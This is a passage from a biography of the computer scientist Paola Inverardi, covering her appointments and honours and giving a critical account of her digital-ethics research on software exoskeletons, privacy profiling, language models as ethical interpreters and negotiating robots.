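Inverardi's web page lists three later appointments, all of which she still holds. In 2022 she joined the scientific council of the CNR, whose laboratory in Pisa she had left in 1994. In 2024 she became a member of the executive committee of the Italian Institute of Technology, a large state-funded research foundation in Genoa. Since 2025 she has sat on the technical and scientific committee of the National Cybersecurity Agency, which protects the country's networks and public services from attack.

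These posts span the governments of Giuseppe Conte, Mario Draghi and Giorgia Meloni, which suggests that she does not owe them to any one party. But they are seats on collective bodies, and there is little public evidence of what she argued for in them.

She has also served on the ACM's Europe Council and its technology policy council, and as vice-chair of its European policy committee. She is now on the committee for ACM fellowships.

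### Honours

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Honorary doctorate from Mälardalen University, Sweden |
| 2012 | Membership of Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars |
| 2013 | Distinguished Service Award of the IEEE's software engineering group (TCSE), for "outstanding and sustained contributions to software engineering community" |
| 2017 | Honorary doctorate from Shibaura Institute of Technology, Tokyo |
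| 2021 | ACM Fellow, "for contributions to software architecture" |
| By 2022 | Fellow of IFIP, the International Federation for Information Processing |
| 2023 | Minerva prize, "Women for Stem" section, for her work as a scientist |
| 2025 | Eccellenza Femminile ("female excellence") international prize |

The ACM fellowship is the clearest recognition of her research. The association chose 71 fellows that year from its worldwide membership and named the field to which she had contributed. The IEEE award is for service to the profession, which in her case included years of running conferences and editing journals.

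Inverardi's two most recent prizes are for women in many professions. The Minerva prize goes to women whose abilities and values make them role models. Thirteen women and one man received it in 2023, including Inverardi, a war reporter and the actress Luisa Ranieri, according to Giulianova News' *Alla rettrice del GSSI Paola Inverardi il Premio Minerva “Women for Stem”* (2023), published before the ceremony in Rome on 13 April. Inverardi received the Eccellenza Femminile prize, the latest honour on her web page, at the Italian Senate on 6 March 2025.

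## Digital ethics: protecting the user of autonomous systems, 2018–2026

Towards the end of her time as rector of the University of L'Aquila, Inverardi began to argue that the standards of correctness in her earlier research were too low for software that acts on a person's behalf. She writes on her web page that with such systems correctness "has taken on new dimensions", and she names privacy and ethics as the critical ones. By the earlier standards, an online shop that is free of deadlocks and answers within a second works correctly, even if it passes its customers' addresses to advertisers.

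### Hard and soft ethics

In 2018 the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi published the distinction between hard and soft ethics on which most of Inverardi's later work relies. Hard ethics covers what laws and regulations require, along with the values that shape them. Soft ethics covers the moral choices left to someone who already obeys the rules. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi et al., 2024), which Inverardi co-wrote, quotes Floridi's description of soft ethics as "post-compliance ethics". For example, the law can oblige a railway company to ask before it tracks a passenger's phone, but the passenger still has to decide whether to agree, and two passengers can decide differently without either doing anything wrong.

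Inverardi set out her position in "The European perspective on responsible computing", a short article in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019. *RobEthiChor*, a 2025 paper on negotiating robots by Memon, Filippone and colleagues, including Inverardi, restates her view that people need some control over the decisions autonomous systems make for them, so these systems must take their users' moral beliefs into account. A manufacturer can build the law into a product because the law is the same for every customer, but if it also builds in the choices that the law leaves open, it makes those choices for the customer. Donati and colleagues regard autonomy as one of the defining features of human ethics, and add that delegating decisions to machines is convenient but takes some of that autonomy away.

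In her 2022 book chapter, "The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems", Inverardi bases the same demand on dignity. She argues that respecting people includes leaving them in control of information about themselves and of what machines decide for them. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024) give an example in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*. A robot in a nursing home chats with residents about their health, brings them pills and water, and records whether they take the pills. It may relieve loneliness, but it cannot feel compassion. If a resident is distressed because only machines come, the robot should notice and hand over to a nurse, even if no law requires it.

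De Sanctis and colleagues also discuss people who are affected by a system's decisions but have no part in them, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's algorithm rejects. Personal preferences give that applicant little protection, because there is no exchange in which software could present those preferences. Protection has to come mainly from hard ethics, such as rules against discrimination.

### The software exoskeleton

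In 2019 Inverardi and four colleagues from L'Aquila (Marco Autili, Davide Di Ruscio, Patrizio Pelliccione and Massimo Tivoli) proposed a "software exoskeleton", personal software that would stand between a user and the digital world. The EXOSOUL research project develops it.

The exoskeleton has to find out what the user prefers, through a questionnaire or from past choices, and store this as a profile, a structured record of what the person would want in different situations. It must then act as a connector between the user and other systems. Inverardi's earlier connectors held back or translated messages to prevent deadlocks, and this one would do so to keep an exchange consistent with the user's profile.

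*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of when such software would help. Alice needs a train ticket, but the machines are out of order, so she opens the ticket website on her phone. She cares about privacy and declines all data sharing, which makes the site slow and hard to use. With the train approaching, she goes back and chooses "strictly necessary", not knowing that this covers whatever any of the site's services might need, including location tracking for cheaper intercity fares and proof of age for children's discounts. An exoskeleton would release only the data needed for the one ordinary ticket she wants.

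The website's owner may not allow this. A mediator can work through a long list of options instantly, but it cannot refuse one item if the site offers them only as a bundle. Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero (2023) acknowledge in *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* that platforms often make users accept everything or go without the service. The exoskeleton is therefore most useful where the user's own device controls the data, as when a phone withholds its location. A company that earns money from personal data has little reason to cooperate further unless the law requires it to.

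### Learning a user's privacy preferences

Di Ruscio and colleagues tested the first two steps on privacy, using data on fitness apps that another research group had collected with a questionnaire and a simulator. The data had 444 entries for questions and other items: 202 about fitness, 113 about the app and its settings, and 129 general ones.

Self-description appears to be a poor guide to how much people care about privacy. The participants had placed themselves in one of four groups: privacy conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters and advanced users. Di Ruscio and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each person's group from their other answers. Its scores, measured as the area under a curve, were all below 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that 96.2% of participants had a close match in the data who had chosen a different group. The 2023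 review, which covers 24 papers, reports that the usual scales for measuring privacy attitudes are also bad at predicting what people do online.

The researchers next let an algorithm form the groups. It represents each person as a list of numbers, one for each setting, and gives common settings less weight. If all four users of an app share their step count, that setting has a weight of log(4/4) = 0, because it doesn't distinguish them. A setting that only two share has a weight of log(4/2). The algorithm compares the lists, picks a typical user as the centre of each group and assigns everyone else to the nearest centre. Di Ruscio and colleagues set the number of groups to three and called them inattentive, attentive and solicitous. These resemble the unconcerned, the pragmatists and the fundamentalists that the American privacy scholar Alan Westin had described decades earlier.

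The network predicted the new groups much better, with scores of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.76. Some improvement was to be expected, because the algorithm had formed the groups from the same kind of answers the network used to predict them. The scores show that the groups are consistent, but they are weak evidence that each group has its own moral attitude.

The last part was PisaRec, a program that recommends settings based on what similar users chose. The researchers hid some of each person's settings and had the program fill them in. When it was given a tenth of the settings, at most 70% of its suggestions were right, and it found fewer than 40% of the hidden ones. When it was given half, the best figures were 85% and 73%. That is accurate enough to be useful for suggestions, but a 15% error rate is high for software that acts without asking, since a user cannot take back data it has already released.

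EXOSOUL needs profiles that work for buying train tickets as well as for fitness apps, so the study's most important claim is that a few general questions separate users better than many questions about fitness. The study's scores do not clearly support this. The questions about the app produced the tightest groups, and the general questions did worse until the researchers added six adaptable ones from the app set, such as whether the company seems trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset is small and that they still have to test the profiles in other fields, such as travel.

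### Preferences as dispositions

Privacy is only one part of a person's soft ethics. Donati and colleagues borrowed the idea of a disposition from philosophy to represent the rest. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, a person can be disposed to help strangers but show it only when a stranger needs help. Dispositions also come in degrees, so one person can be more helpful than another.

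The proposal builds on an EXOSOUL questionnaire with 13 everyday scenarios. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. Respondents are asked whether they would stop and help. Another asks whether they would steal fruit from a private park when the gate is open, the trees are full of ripe fruit and nobody is around. They answer yes or no, then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four considerations influenced them: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their own experience and respect for the law.

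The scenarios fall into 2⁴ = 16 categories, according to which of the four considerations they put pressure on. Donati and colleagues intend a preference shown in one scenario to apply to its whole category, so that the software can handle situations no questionnaire has covered. They would record somebody who steals the fruit and gives the law a low score as disposed to defy the law. This is a big step, because plenty of people who would take an apple from an open garden would never drive without insurance.

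Before recording a disposition, the software has to check that the answer is consistent with the scores. If a person helps the clerk, the software accepts the answer when they score the consequences for others as 4 but discards it when they score them as 1. Donati and colleagues call this check an "oracle" because they assume it exists and leave building it for later.

The oracle will be hard to build. Somebody may help the clerk only because the queue is holding them up too, and that answer would fail the check even though it is sincere. Somebody else may steal the fruit and still give the law a 5 because they were torn. Whoever programs the oracle has to decide which reasons make sense, and so makes some of the moral judgements that the method is supposed to collect from users.

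### Language models as interpreters

Because nobody will fill in a questionnaire for every new situation, EXOSOUL's researchers plan a system that turns text, sound and video from a user's life into short descriptions, has language models interpret them, and builds a profile from the results. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE* (2025), Migliarini, Memon and colleagues, including Inverardi, tested only the interpretation step. They presented the study at the 2025 edition of ASE, the automated software engineering conference that Inverardi had chaired in 2008.

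They turned 30 questionnaire items into statements about something a person had done, such as handing in a wallet with 1,000 euros and no identification. They gave these to 16 language models, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to small models that run on an ordinary computer. The models received no examples or special training. Each had to choose whether utilitarianism (based on consequences), deontology (based on duties) or virtue ethics (based on character) best applied, then judge whether the act was acceptable under that theory and explain why. Three ethicists answered the same questions.

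On average, 73.3% of the models agreed on the theory and 86.7% on whether the act was acceptable. These figures measure agreement among the models, not accuracy. Agreement on the theory cannot fall below 37.5%, because when 16 models choose among three theories, at least six must choose the same one. For a freelancer who downloads pirated software to finish an urgent job, the most popular theory got only six votes, but 15 of the 16 models called the act unacceptable. For a person who helps the postal clerk, seven models chose utilitarianism, while two of the three ethicists chose virtue ethics.

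The explanations were better, and in a sample of 180, more than 90% fitted the theory that the model had chosen. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that software should act alone when the models agree and ask a person when they disagree. Asking a person is sound advice, since the models tended to disagree on the cases that also divided the ethicists. Letting the software act alone when the models agree is riskier, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

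The study also does not yet profile anyone. One of its statements is about a traveller who accepts all cookies when buying a flight. Approval from every model would not establish whether the exoskeleton's own user minds. To find out, the planned system would have to monitor the user closely, and so collect some of their most private data.

### Robots that negotiate

Users' preferences also conflict with one another. In the example Memon and colleagues use to explain RobEthiChor, two robots are each taking a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, and both need a lift with room for one. Each passenger has graded dispositions such as "give precedence to elderly people", with separate grades for airports and hospitals. Each has also told their robot about that day's conditions, such as an injury or a flight about to leave.

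The robots take turns to make offers. An offer consists of the task (taking the lift) and some of the passenger's conditions. The first offer discloses one condition, and each later offer adds another, so that the passengers reveal no more than they have to. The robot that receives an offer calculates

U = grades for the other passenger's disclosed conditions − grades for its own passenger's conditions

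and takes both sets of grades from its own passenger's profile. If U is above zero, it gives way. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer. If both robots run out of offers, they fall back on a standard rule such as first come, first served.

Three of Inverardi's collaborators' later choices make the arithmetic easy to follow in a newer version of the method. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) published it in June 2026 as *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*. Inverardi is not an author. Here a single robot negotiates on behalf of two people. It is guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom in a shopping centre when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Their profiles include these ranks:

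| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

Bob interrupted, so the robot starts with his offer, which discloses his age. Alice's ranks give U = 2 − (4 + 3) = −5, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. It then evaluates Alice's case using Bob's ranks, which give her child and her hurry 5 + 3 = 8 and his age 4, so U = 8 − 4 = 4 and Bob gives way. The child alone would be enough, since 5 − 4 = 1, and in that case the robot need not use the second condition.

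The method's most attractive feature is that Bob loses by his own values, and nobody else decides how much a child or old age should count. But the method also gives him a reason to be less generous. If he ranked children and hurry at 1 each, U would be 2 − 4 = −2, and he would never give way to Alice. Considerate users would keep yielding to inconsiderate ones. Users could also invent an emergency. Reichert and colleagues have the robot check some claims, such as by scanning a boarding pass, but otherwise assume that people cooperate and leave deliberate cheating to future work.

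Memon and colleagues tested RobEthiChor on two real robots with ten invented users, 17 dispositions and two settings, an airport and a hospital. The robots negotiated four times in each setting for each of the 45 possible pairs of users. They reached agreement in 140 of 180 runs at the airport (77.8%) and 132 of 180 in the hospital (73.3%), and took 0.67 seconds on average. A pair's four runs in a setting always ended the same way, so the results amount to agreement for 35 of the 45 pairs at the airport and 33 in the hospital. For 16 pairs the outcome depended on the setting, as the designers intended.

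Every outcome matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles. In a simulation with ten fictional users, Reichert and colleagues also got the expected outcome in all 90 cases. These tests confirm that the programs follow their rules, but not that a real Bob would think the robot had treated him fairly. Reichert and colleagues propose user studies as a next step to examine that question. Airports would also have to buy compatible robots, since a robot cannot negotiate with one that does not use the protocol.

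### Adjusting to the user

The Italian research ministry funds two projects that extend this work. In HALO, a mediator would use a person's moral preferences to set a system's level of autonomy, then divide control between the software and the people involved. The nursing-home robot that calls a nurse is a simple case. RoboChor is about teams of robots that share a space with people. It aims to use a description of the mission, including people's ethical preferences, to generate the software that coordinates the robots, much as Inverardi's earlier tools generated connectors. As with the connectors, the quality of the description would limit the quality of the software.

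Inverardi called her keynote at ASE 2025 "The core property of ethical aware Autonomous Systems: Adaptation". RobEthiChor already adapts to location, using the monitoring loop of self-adaptive systems to detect when a user has moved from an airport to a hospital and switch to the right set of grades. But the user has to have entered both sets, and the loop cannot detect when a user has changed their mind.

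She also co-wrote a short paper, "A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime", listed in the programme of SEAMS (2026), a conference on self-adaptive systems. Her colleagues wrote a position paper on a closely related subject without her in February 2026. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that ethical preferences are rarely fully known or stable. They want designers to stop fixing these preferences in advance and instead specify how a system should learn them, revise them and deal with conflicts, always within the law. They report no experiments. Their proposal would help a user whose values change, but software that revises a person's moral profile without asking could start making the choices that the exoskeleton was meant to leave to its user.
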